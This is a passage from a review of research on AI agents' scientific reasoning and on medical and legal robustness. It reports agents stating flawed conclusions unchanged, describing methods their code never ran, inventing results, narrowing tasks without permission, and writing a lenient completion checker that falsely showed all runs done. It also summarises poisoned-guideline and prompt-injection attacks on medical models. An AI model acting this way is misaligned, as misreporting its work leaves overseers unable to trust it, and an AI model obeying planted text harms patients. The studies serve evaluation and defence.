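| Known procedure | Molecular simulation | Simulates a material to calculate its properties |
| Known procedure | Surface construction | Builds a computer model of a molecule on a catalyst |
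| Known procedure | Machine learning | Trains a program to predict the energy of materials |
| Known procedure | Atomic force microscopy | Operates a microscope and analyses its images |
| Planning | Retrosynthesis | Plans how to make a molecule from chemicals on sale |
| Open question | Structure elucidation | Identifies a molecule from its spectra |
| Open question | Qualitative analysis | Identifies the ions dissolved in a sample |
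| Open question | Circuit inference | Works out a hidden network of resistors |

The study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two simple scaffolds. In one, called ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single text, while the other uses structured tool calls. With detailed guidance, the best agents scored close to the maximum on molecular simulation and surface construction. On the hardest versions of structure elucidation and qualitative analysis, even the best agent scored below 60%.

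In those two domains, the chance that every repeated run succeeds (pass^*k*) fell below 0.05 by four to six runs, although a caption in the same paper puts it below 0.1 by four runs. Either way, the agents solved hardly any tasks every time. The runs used a setting that adds some randomness, so a less random setting might give more consistent results.

The researchers also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. In the machine-learning domain, one or two of these steps raised the success rate. In structure elucidation, qualitative analysis and retrosynthesis, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run. In open questions like these, the decisive inference often comes late.

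### Evidence that agents did not use

To study how the agents reasoned, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps of 626 ReAct trajectories as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, and draw links between them. A program then searched for patterns such as ignored evidence, which it counted when no link led from a tool's result to a later step. The table gives the percentage of trajectories that contained each pattern.

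| Pattern | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence ignored | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Hypothesis never tested | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| No hypothesis ever revised | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It proposed an ester with an isopropyl group, which is a CH attached to two CH₃ groups. It then used a tool to simulate the molecule's hydrogen NMR spectrum, which showed a signal at 1.46 parts per million from the six hydrogens of the two CH₃ groups. The measured spectrum had a similar signal at 1.43, but from only three hydrogens. The agent recognised the mismatch and wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." Two messages later, it submitted the isopropyl ester as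 its final answer, explaining that simulations are approximate.

A simulation can misplace a signal slightly, but the proposed structure determines the number of hydrogens. The agent also cited a signal at 5.05, split into four peaks, as support for its answer. The splitting was evidence against that answer, because a CH next to one CH₃ group gives four peaks, while a CH next to two gives seven.

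Claude left such contradictions unresolved in 23% of its trajectories, GPT-4o in 24% and GPT-OSS in 8%. These rates are lower than the headline figures but are better evidence of bad reasoning, because the agent had a clear reason to revise its position and did not.

The 68% for ignored evidence is harder to interpret because a run counts if it leaves even one result unused, which makes longer runs more likely to count. If an agent left 8% of its results unused at random, a run with 14 results would have a 69% chance of counting. The labelling instructions also defined every tool result as evidence, including messages about routine operations such as saving a file. Ignored evidence was most common in the known procedures, at 82%, compared with 60% for the open questions. Since the agents did best on known procedures, many of the unused results were probably harmless.

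The 71% figure has a similar weakness, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to revise it. The table also shows that Claude revised hypotheses after contrary evidence about three times as often as GPT-OSS. This difference fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that stronger models do not structure their reasoning differently.

Three experts reviewed the labels for 25 trajectories and agreed with 95.7% of them. However, they seem to have judged only the labels and links that Claude had produced, so their agreement is little evidence of how many links it missed. Claude was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure of, and every missing link can make it look as if an agent ignored evidence. Claude was also one of the three models tested.

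None of the three models dates from 2026. The scaffolds were basic and allowed only 20 to 40 model calls per task. When a conversation grew too long, the software cut earlier tool results to 100 characters, so an agent may sometimes have ignored evidence because it had been cut. GPT-OSS produced malformed output in 41% of its trajectories.

The researchers argue that better scaffolds cannot solve the problem. According to the paper's abstract, the base model accounts for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the scaffold for only 1.5%. In the body of the paper, however, the 41.4% is attributed to reasoning ability, which the researchers estimated from short tests for each model in each domain, so it can also reflect differences between domains. The 1.5% applies only to two simple scaffolds. Other scaffolds can matter far more, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games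 showed.

### Newer agents on real research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was how to control the persona a language model adopts, and the other was how to detect that the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and a separate budget for experiments. An author of each original paper graded the agent's paper on the conference's six-point scale. The scores were 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

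The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines, and needed human help with only a few problems, such as a software bug. They were weak at interpreting the results. On the persona question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work, an inference the reviewer called "a huge leap".

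These agents gave up hypotheses on weak evidence, whereas the agent that kept the isopropyl ester held on to its hypothesis against decisive evidence. Telling agents to revise more often would make them more likely to drop hypotheses too early. They need to judge how much a particular result proves.

Criticism from AI reviewers did not help much either. One reviewer, a separate model that saw only the finished draft, never recommended acceptance, and many of its objections matched those of the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

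Two papers are a very small sample. The graders were co-authors of the evaluation, had answered the same questions themselves, and knew that an AI had written the papers. The core team also disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. A repeat of one experiment, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, had similar problems, though that agent overspent early and ran out of money after about two days.

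In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied many more trajectories in less depth. Their collection, AutoResearchEval, contains 800 trajectories from eight combinations of model and scaffold, on 100 tasks taken from published research in seven fields. Agents received the background and the unresolved question, but not the paper's conclusions. Experts read trajectories and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. A judge agent with access to the code, data and logs then searched every trajectory for these patterns.

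In the most common pattern, seen in 82.5% of runs, the agent found a critical flaw in its own work and reported the conclusion unchanged. One agent discovered that the baseline in its comparison was broken. It could have fixed this with one line of code, but it didn't, and it opened its abstract with the faulty comparison. In 72.1% of runs, the report described a method that the code did not carry out. Crashes and other engineering faults made up only 7.9% of failures.

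The judge agent agreed fairly well with experts on 50 trajectories, with a kappa of 0.75. But Fei and colleagues have less confidence in its labels for patterns that concern depth of reasoning, including the pattern behind the 82.5% figure. The software also made the judge discuss every stage of the research and rejected its analyses if they lacked depth, which may have encouraged it to find faults. The judge found about 16 faults per run, and an equally close audit of human research would find some of the same ones.

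### A benchmark of unsolved problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the newest test, was released in October and uses problems that nobody has solved. Ten scientists, most of them connected to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions that a successful follow-up must meet. Nine agents saw these conditions before they started, had no time limit and could resume work up to five times.

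None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, which covers problems such as invented work or numbers that do not match the logs. The table shows five of the nine agents.

| Agent | Papers passing the integrity check, of 15 | Integrity conditions met (%) | Research conditions met (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7 | 74.9 |
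| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4 | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5 | 66.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3 | 60.2 |

Strict scoring again explains part of the zero success rate. In 128 papers, required files or records were inadequate, which does not necessarily mean the science was wrong. But 83 papers also missed scientific targets. Integrity seems to be improving quickly with newer models, but GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the top scorer, so another judge should confirm its lead. Scientists read some of the papers without knowing which agent wrote them. They made 41 criticisms about whether the papers met their goals, and the automated grading agreed with all of them. But all of these papers had failed, so this agreement does not show that the judge would recognise a successful one.

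Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 papers, but Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the same model had hidden or misrepresented its results. They looked for deception in support of a more attractive conclusion, whereas the integrity check also fails a paper for an unintended mismatch with its code. In the runs by Kirgis and colleagues, the main agent was also told to check its helpers' work, and it caught five cases of invented or misreported results before they reached the final paper.

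To find out why the agents failed, Lee and colleagues read 64 trajectories. In 58 of them, the agent checked its work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from the launch program instead of the plan, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started. The agent kept relying on this result in later reviews, and the error went uncorrected, as assumed in the compounding model.

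In 21 of the 64 trajectories, the agent narrowed the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. Scientists also narrow their projects, often for good reasons, but an agent that does so without permission may answer an easier question than the one it was given.

The researchers found a third problem in 34 trajectories, where the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of continuing to work. GPT-5.6 Sol did this after its method missed its data-efficiency target and did worse than the baseline on three further materials. This behaviour is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than the faulty checker, because the agent reported the shortfall honestly and a scientist might reasonably have stopped there too.

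### Can replication replace good reasoning?

One objection to all these studies is that scientists judge a result by whether others can confirm it, not by the reasoning that led to it. If an independent laboratory finds the same effect, it hardly matters that the agent ignored half of its evidence.

Confirmed discoveries give this objection considerable weight. AlphaFold predicts protein structures without writing any reasoning, and biologists use it because its predictions have often matched structures measured in the laboratory. *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson et al., 2025) reports that a team of agents, guided by a human researcher, designed 92 small antibody fragments against the coronavirus. In laboratory tests, two bound better to recent variants. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, proposes computer programs and keeps those that score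 well in automatic tests. In each case, the evidence for the result comes from the test, so an antibody fragment shown to work still works even if the reasoning behind it was flawed.

Ríos-García and colleagues reply that if an agent reaches a correct answer while ignoring contrary evidence, nobody knows how reliable it will be on new problems. That is a good reason to test the agent's next result before trusting it, but not to doubt a result that has already passed an independent test.

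A more practical difficulty is the cost of testing. As a hypothetical example, suppose agents propose 1,000 hypotheses, and a first experiment detects 80% of the true ones and gives a false positive for 5% of the false ones. Other laboratories then repeat every experiment that gave a positive result, with the same error rates.

| Share of hypotheses that are true | Positive first results | Share of these that are true | True findings confirmed | Replications per confirmed true finding |
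|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87.5 | 46% | 32 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 200 | 80% | 128 | 1.6 |

Replication works well in both rows, leaving only about two false findings, but each discovery takes less work to confirm when agents propose better hypotheses. Good reasoning matters most where a replication takes months or needs patients, because other scientists will often rely on results that nobody has repeated. Ignoring the work of replication also makes AI systems look better than they are, since a developer can publicise the few successes without mentioning the failures.

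Replication can also confirm a measurement without supporting the conclusion drawn from it. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues supplied a script that reproduced every result in their papers. Someone who ran it would see the same detectors fail, but would still have no reason to believe that every possible detector must fail.

Fei and colleagues describe an agent that had to train a program on examples to predict the solutions of differential equations. The instructions happened to state the exact solution of one equation, so the agent submitted that formula and never used the training data. The formula's error was almost zero, and would be just as low if anyone repeated the test, but the formula is useless for other equations. Fei and colleagues judged that agents had succeeded for the wrong reason in 43.8% of all runs.

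Most papers are published after peer review but without independent replication. A few experts read the paper, usually without repeating the work, so a paper written by an AI can pass without anyone having confirmed its result. Review decisions can also depend on the committee. NeurIPS has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

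An outside check is enough when the agent can't influence it and it tests the claim itself. A laboratory measurement of whether an antibody fragment binds meets this standard, as does a program that verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof. A completion checker written by the agent does not meet it, and a benchmark score is not enough to show that the agent has found a general method unless the test includes new cases on which a memorised or copied answer would fail.

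When no affordable experiment can settle a claim, someone has to examine the reasoning behind it. *AGON* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) describes a research system in which separate critics, which start without the earlier conversation, look for faults in each result. A human scientist sets the critics' standards and can stop any result from going further.

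## Robustness to noise and changed wording

Most of the medical and legal questions so far were tidy. Real records contain typing errors, reports about unrelated complaints, and facts in no particular order. Two doctors may also describe the same patient in different words. Researchers test whether a model can handle this by altering a case and checking whether the answer changes.

### What should change the answer

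A robust system passes two tests. Its answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes, and it moves to the new right answer when a decisive detail changes. If *f*(*x*) is the system's answer to a case *x*, *x′* is the altered case and *y′* is the right answer to the altered case, then

- after an irrelevant change, *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*)
- after a decisive change, *f*(*x′*) = *y′*

The woman with swollen knuckles and a strongly positive anti-CCP test should still be diagnosed with rheumatoid arthritis if her doctor misspells the name of the antibody. But if the test is negative and she has had scaly patches on her elbows for a year, psoriatic arthritis becomes more likely and the answer should change. A program that prints "rheumatoid arthritis" for every patient would give the right answer despite the misspelling. It would also look accurate on the Bhubaneswar records, where most patients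 had the disease, but it would misdiagnose every patient who didn't.

In the lender's case, the result is the same whether the borrower sent the £50 by phone or paid it at a bank counter. But if he paid in September 2024 instead of September 2021, the six years had already run out, so the payment could not restart them and the claim is too late. Changing that one digit reverses the correct answer, even though rewording the whole account would not. A program that always answered "in time" would be perfectly stable, but it would not help a lender decide whether to sue.

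Changing the answer often is no better. A program that chooses between "in time" and "too late" by coin toss reverses its answer after about half of the changes, whether they are decisive or irrelevant.

### Both tests in criminal law

In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on short criminal cases in Chinese, asking models to name the statutes that apply. In one test, they changed a decisive fact, such as the defendant's intent or the amount of money involved. In the other, they inserted text that should make no difference, such as an irrelevant expert opinion or a statute that does not apply.

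Researchers compared GPT-5.2 on its own with LexGuard, a system they built around the same model. In LexGuard, one agent looks for facts and statutes that support the prosecution, and another does the same for the defence. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, then tests the facts against statutes that the researchers translated into formal rules.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 alone | LexGuard |
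|---|---|---|
| Answer changes after a decisive change | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Statutes are correct after a decisive change | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Answer stays the same after an irrelevant insertion | 0.06 | 0.26 |

GPT-5.2 changed its answer in about 94% of the cases where it should not have, which is more often than in the cases where it should have. Its fairly good score in the first row is therefore poor evidence that it recognised which facts mattered. The first row is also less informative than the second because it counts any change, even from one wrong answer to another. Prompting the model to reason step by step hardly helped, with scores of 0.75 for changing its answer when it should and 0.04 for keeping it when it should.

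The 94% overstates how unstable GPT-5.2 would be in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the insertions to mislead the model, which is a harder test than harmless rewording. Each answer is also a list of statutes, so adding even one counts as a change, and some lists might have changed even if the model had received the same text twice. The comparison with LexGuard is fairer because both systems received the same insertions. LexGuard did better on both tests, but it still kept its answer only about a quarter of the time. Its rules cover only statutes, so it could not check an argument that depends on court decisions.

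### Decisive findings that models overlook

In *MedEinst*, a separate group, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), tested decisive changes in medicine. They built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. In the first case of each pair, two diagnoses are almost equally probable. To make the second case, a language model replaced the findings that favour the right diagnosis with findings that favour the other one, and left the rest unchanged. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and approved 96.1% of them.

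The table covers only the pairs in which the model diagnosed the first case correctly. The second and fourth columns follow from the published accuracy figures.

| Model | Switched to the new right diagnosis (%) | Kept the old diagnosis (%) | Gave another diagnosis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 52 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 | 61 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 43 | 28 |

The researchers attribute the errors to the Einstellung effect, which in psychology means relying on a familiar solution when a problem requires a different one. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning made no use of the decisive findings.

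Random guessing is a simpler explanation that fits the figures almost as well. Someone who ignored the decisive findings and tossed a coin between the two diagnoses would get about half of the first cases right, then keep the old diagnosis in half of those pairs. GPT-5 got about 54% of the first cases right and kept the old diagnosis in 52% of those pairs. The models clearly made poor use of the decisive findings, but this does not show that a strong habit prevented them from doing better. The researchers also chose close cases, so the error rates should be lower for typical patients.

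The decisive fact is harder to miss in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025). Its test, mARC-QA, has 100 multiple-choice questions, many of which combine a familiar cue with a fact that cancels it. In one, a lethargic patient takes blood thinners, which would normally raise suspicion of a brain bleed, but this patient has no brain. On another question, about blood pressure and an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 recommended measuring the pressure on the forehead with a specialised cuff that does not exist. Fifty-three of the questions include the option to seek more information, so the model must also decide whether it has enough to act on.

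Five physicians averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. These models date from around the end of 2024.

The physicians' score of 66% raises the suspicion that some of the questions are faulty, but Kim and colleagues found no systematic flaws in the eight questions that both the physicians and DeepSeek-R1 clearly failed. The 20 questions, out of 100, that most of the physicians got wrong were also no harder for the model than the rest. It scored 51% on those 20 and about 52% on the other 80, where the physicians averaged 73%. The 14-point gap is not an estimate of how far models trail doctors in ordinary practice, because the comparison group had only five physicians and the researchers wrote the questions to exploit weaknesses they expected in the models.

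The same study also tested the effect of irrelevant changes by having each model answer every question 15 times, with the patient's age shifted by up to ten days between runs. On the 20 questions that most physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 was fairly consistent, but often consistently wrong. It answered 45% of these questions correctly in at least 11 of the 15 runs, and another 40% incorrectly in at least 11.

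*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) has since tested 61 models on a collection of medical benchmarks. The average score was 36.8% on mARC-QA and 78.4% on MedQA, so for most models, a good exam score still does not guarantee a good score on questions where the familiar answer is wrong. The models range from very small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so the average does not show whether the best have caught up with the physicians.

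### When the right option disappears

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the right option in 100 MedQA exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether this was now the correct choice, and 68 questions passed. The researchers then gave six models both versions of these questions.

DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57 (8.8 percentage points), OpenAI's o3-mini from 65 to 54 (16.2 points), and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29 (38.2 points). The other three models had drops in between, but the paper's text and table don't match on which model had which drop.

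Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through the case should do equally well on both versions of the question, because the medical content is the same. They take the drop in performance as a sign that the models were matching patterns.

However, removing the right answer makes the task harder, even if the medicine stays the same. When the right answer is listed, a model only needs to pick the best option. When it is missing, the model has to reject every remaining option, including any that is nearly right. In one question, the right answer was "Reassurance". A doctor who no longer saw that option might reasonably choose the mildest treatment on offer instead of rejecting them all. The study did not test any doctors, so we cannot tell from it how much of the drop comes from the harder task.

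Models may also avoid this kind of option whatever the question. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports a change in the other direction on questions about medical images, where replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" raised GPT-5's accuracy by 5.25 points. The model may have readily dismissed "Unknown", which helps when that option is wrong but would hurt if it were right. Accuracy could also have risen simply because the model had one fewer plausible option to choose from.

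Asking the same 68 questions without any options would better test the pattern-matching claim. If the model wrote "reassurance", its medical reasoning would be intact and only the unusual option would have misled it. Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiment without options suggests that seeing the right answer helps models, but they used different questions and models, so their experiment does not show how much of the drop in Bedi and colleagues' experiment came from not seeing the right answer.

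The sample is also small. DeepSeek-R1's drop is a net loss of six questions, and its published 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points. The limits of all the published intervals correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 74 rather than 68, so the intervals may come from an earlier version of the test set.

The two models trained to reason had the smallest drops, which is some reason to expect newer models to do better. The original questions can no longer be used to measure such progress. The older o1 still leads Vals AI's *MedQA* ranking, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

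Training models to reason does not reliably make them robust. *Context Matching is not Reasoning* tested models including o1 and four other reasoning models on questions that broke some of the usual assumptions of multiple choice. The models' answers became inconsistent, especially those of the smaller models, and reasoning sometimes made the results worse. Warner and colleagues found that the order of the options can also matter, particularly for smaller models and Grok 4.

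### Irrelevant text and typing errors

The strongest models do much better when the noise is plainly irrelevant. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models whether chest X-rays were normal or abnormal. They then gave the patient's history as many as five invented reports about unrelated matters, such as a knee X-ray or a brain scan.

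| Model | Accuracy without irrelevant reports | Accuracy with five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| MedGemma | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Changing the wording of the instructions had little effect on the best models in this experiment. Across four versions with the same meaning, GPT-5's answers had a kappa of 0.95 and Gemini's 0.96. MedGemma 1.5 lost 14 points despite its medical training.

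A second experiment by Restrepo and colleagues shows why these good results are not enough for robustness. They replaced each normal X-ray with an abnormal one, and vice versa, but left the accompanying text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy, measured against the original diagnosis, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82, so it gave nearly the same answers to opposite images. When they kept the image and swapped the text instead, accuracy fell to 0.18.

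The models had some reason to rely on the text, because GPT-5 scored 0.83 with the text alone and 0.67 with the image alone. But a radiologist who noticed that the image contradicted the history would report the conflict, and the models could not do so because they had to choose between "normal" and "abnormal". If a model ignores old knee reports but also ignores the current chest X-ray, its stable answers do not show that it can separate relevant from irrelevant information.

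Irrelevant text lowers accuracy more when it resembles evidence. *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on MedQA questions with one added sentence, which either mentioned a medical detail about someone other than the patient or used a medical term as a joke or metaphor. Accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points, and by 19 to 32 points when the researchers selected the sentences that most favoured a wrong option. In one example, the patient's aunt says her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers, and Llama-3.1-8B changes its answer from "smudge cells" to "teardrop cells".

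Thinking before answering reduced the drop in Qwen3-8B's score but did not remove it. With the ordinary distracting sentences, the model lost 7.5 points with thinking on and 13.1 with thinking off.

Hong and colleagues also found that an apparent fix can fail the second test. They switched off selected attention heads, the parts of a model that control which earlier words it draws on. With misleading sentences, average accuracy across four models rose from 40.8% to 58.8%. But when the extra sentence pointed to the right option, the same fix lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 32.9%. The models were avoiding whatever the sentence suggested instead of ignoring it, and a test with only misleading sentences would have made the fix look successful. Blocking the models' access to the sentence gave accuracies of 64.4% when it was misleading and 65.0% when it was helpful, both close to their accuracy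 without it.

In law, there is much less evidence on ordinary noise. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* reports a small experiment in which three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, answered 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams. The researchers added a typing error every two, three or four words, put 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before and after the question, or scattered such sentences through it. Accuracy generally fell and the ranking of the models changed. The researchers draw no firm conclusions from such a small test, and the typing errors were more frequent than in most people's writing.

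Their printed example also shows how easily a supposedly harmless change can alter the facts. In the original, a man values a property "on demand" of a client. One of the random errors swapped two letters, changing this to "no demand". Whether the client asked for the valuation could affect whether there was a contract, so a model that changed its answer after this edit might be reading correctly.

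### What newer models have overcome

Frontier models now cope well with reworded instructions and irrelevant background reports. Spelling mistakes were already a minor problem for GPT-4. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, cites earlier work in which three single-character errors did not change GPT-4's score on medical questions. In Alkaeed's own tests, older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 generally tolerated synonyms but often failed when word order changed.

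Feng and colleagues' experiment with shuffled findings showed that the order of the facts still affects much newer models. Irrelevant details that resemble one of the possible answers also still mislead small models. The good results with knee reports do not show that frontier models would answer correctly despite a sentence like the one about the parrot.

Missing facts are a harder problem, because the right response is then to say what the answer depends on instead of giving a diagnosis or a verdict. If the borrower's account leaves out what the £50 was for, the answer should change from "in time" to "it depends on what the payment was for". Training models to reason may make them worse at this. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites research by Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that such training reduced models' ability to hold back an answer by an average of 24%.

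In medicine, the clearest remaining weakness is AI models' failure to respond to decisive changes in a case, although most of the evidence comes from 2025 models and deliberately difficult cases. A hospital that tests a new model only with typing errors and paraphrases will mostly be checking what the model already does well. For each case, the hospital should also prepare a version in which one changed finding reverses the diagnosis, and another in which that finding is missing, to see whether the model asks for it.

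## Robustness to planted falsehoods and hostile inputs

Adversarial robustness means that an agent still gives the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input to cause a wrong one. Typing errors and irrelevant old reports get into a patient's file by accident, but an attacker can choose the most damaging change, such as a false sentence about the fact that decides the case, so average accuracy is a poor guide to adversarial robustness.

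### Average and worst cases

Suppose a hospital writes ten variants of each of 1,000 patients' cases, and its diagnostic system is 95% accurate on each variant. The share of patients for whom all ten answers are right depends on how much the errors fall on the same patients.

| Where the errors fall | Patients with all ten answers right |
|---|---|
| On the same 50 patients every time | 95% |
| Independently | 60% |
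| On a different 50 patients each time | 50% |

With *n* variants of each patient's case and an accuracy of *p* on each variant, the share of patients diagnosed correctly on every variant lies between 1 − *n*(1 − *p*) and *p*. With 20 variants and 95% accuracy, the lower limit is zero, so every patient could have a variant that leads to a wrong diagnosis.

Noise produces a more or less random variant, so the average risk is 5% in all three rows. An opponent looks for a variant that fails. In the last row, such a variant exists for half of the patients, though finding it takes some luck or practice on the same model.

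People with a motive to mislead an agent are often ordinary participants. A patient may want a strong painkiller, and a borrower may want a lender's claim to look as if it was filed too late. A supplement maker can publish a web page that a medical agent will find, and a scientist can write a paper knowing that an AI may review it. Others introduce errors by accident, like a patient who repeats a false claim from the internet or a hospital that leaves an outdated guideline in its database. An honest mistake can spoil the answer just as badly as a deliberate falsehood, but it is less likely to be the kind of error the model handles worst.

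### False medical claims

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, added one false sentence to each of 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. The sentence always supported a particular wrong option. Average accuracy across 11 configurations of models fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Of the questions that a model had answered correctly before, it now got 51.5% wrong, usually by choosing the option that the sentence supported. The apparent source of the claim made a large difference:

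| The false claim appears as | Right answers lost (%) |
|---|---|
| A guideline, discharge note or hospital procedure | 69.5 |
| A plain statement | 65.2 |
| The patient's own belief | 18.5 |

Invented exceptions, such as a reason not to give this patient the usual drug, did the most damage (64.1%), while striking but irrelevant details did much less (20.9%). Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a similar result from another study, in which mistakes in realistic discharge notes misled 20 models more often than mistakes in social media conversations did.

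Zhou and colleagues had a panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers review a sample of the altered questions. The panel thought the original answer was still right in 84.3% of them, so some departures from that answer may have been reasonable. The panel also found that 34 of 89 responses were wrong in a way that could cause serious harm. Of those 89, 75 were wrong, a higher share than in the whole benchmark, so the rate of serious harm for a typical response is probably lower. The study did not have doctors answer the altered questions, and a convincing fake guideline might mislead many of them too.

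Warning the three tested models that the added information might be false reduced the share of lost answers by 10 to 14 percentage points, but most of the losses remained.

*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, July 2026) tested the effect of placing a debunked health claim, labelled as unsupported, before a question. The claims were often only loosely related to the questions. Four small models answered 100 items from each of three datasets, and the claims lowered average accuracy from 63.4% to 56.2%. Replacing medical terms with everyday words lowered it by only 1.4 points. In one case, adding a claim about triage in intensive care changed three models' answers from "yes" to "maybe" on a question about lung cancer survival.

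The drop ranged from 2.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 12.4 for Mistral-7B. In Zhao and Yang's table, the confidence intervals with and without the false claims overlap for three of the four models, although they write that the intervals do not overlap. The effect could still be real, since each model answered the same questions both times, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. Every claim carried the label, so the experiment can't show how much the label helped.

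An agent that searches for guidelines also has to decide which source to trust. Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, gave 21 models 500 fictional hospital cases, each with a genuine guideline excerpt and a copy containing one alteration, such as a missing drug warning. The models chose the altered copy 40.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. In about two-thirds of these wrong choices, the model's explanation treated the two excerpts as equivalent.

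The order of the excerpts mattered more than their content. Accuracy was 82.3% when the genuine excerpt came first and 36.7% when the altered one did. If an opponent can influence the order of search results, the accuracy to expect is the lower figure, not the average of 59.4%. However, the models had to pick one of the two excerpts, whereas a real agent could look for a third source. The study's figures for each type of alteration are less reliable, because the counts for the types add up to about 12,000 and the study included only 10,500 choices.

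Omar and colleagues also cite their earlier study, from 2025, of fabricated clinical details planted in prompts, where hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 83% depending on the model. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes that study as unlike real-world use because it relied on intentional misrepresentation. This is a good reason not to treat the rates as typical of a clinic, but a weaker objection to a worst-case test, since an attacker would also misrepresent details intentionally.

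A model can accept a falsehood without endangering the patient. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) tested five models on 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which mentioned something that does not exist, such as an invented bracket system. Of the 500 answers, 89.8% contained unsupported content, mostly citations that the researchers could not verify. Only 13.0%, or 65 answers, could have changed a treatment decision. The scoring rules largely confine such answers to the 45 questions with a false premise, so the rate on those questions could be as high as 29%. The same questions tended to produce these answers in all five models, which suggests that a falsehood that misleads one model will often mislead others.

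Hostile text can also contain instructions instead of false claims. Instructions hidden in documents have changed the medical advice that models give and the reviews that AI systems write of scientific papers. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* warns that such attacks could cause medication errors without the user noticing anything unusual.

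### False legal authority

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, August 2026) tested how models respond to altered legislation, using 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another. Each model answered from memory, then with the genuine texts, and then with versions that another model had subtly altered to support a wrong option. Prompts that included texts warned that some details might be misleading.

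One question concerns a 1983 regulation that replaced the catch rules for saithe but left those for herring in place. The altered text adds that the regulation applies to "all fishing voyages" and replaces all temporary arrangements. It also moves the herring provisions elsewhere. These changes make the wrong option, that the new regulation covers both fish, appear correct.

Molfetta and colleagues measure resistance with two indices. If *R* is accuracy from memory, *G* accuracy with genuine texts and *A* accuracy with altered texts, then

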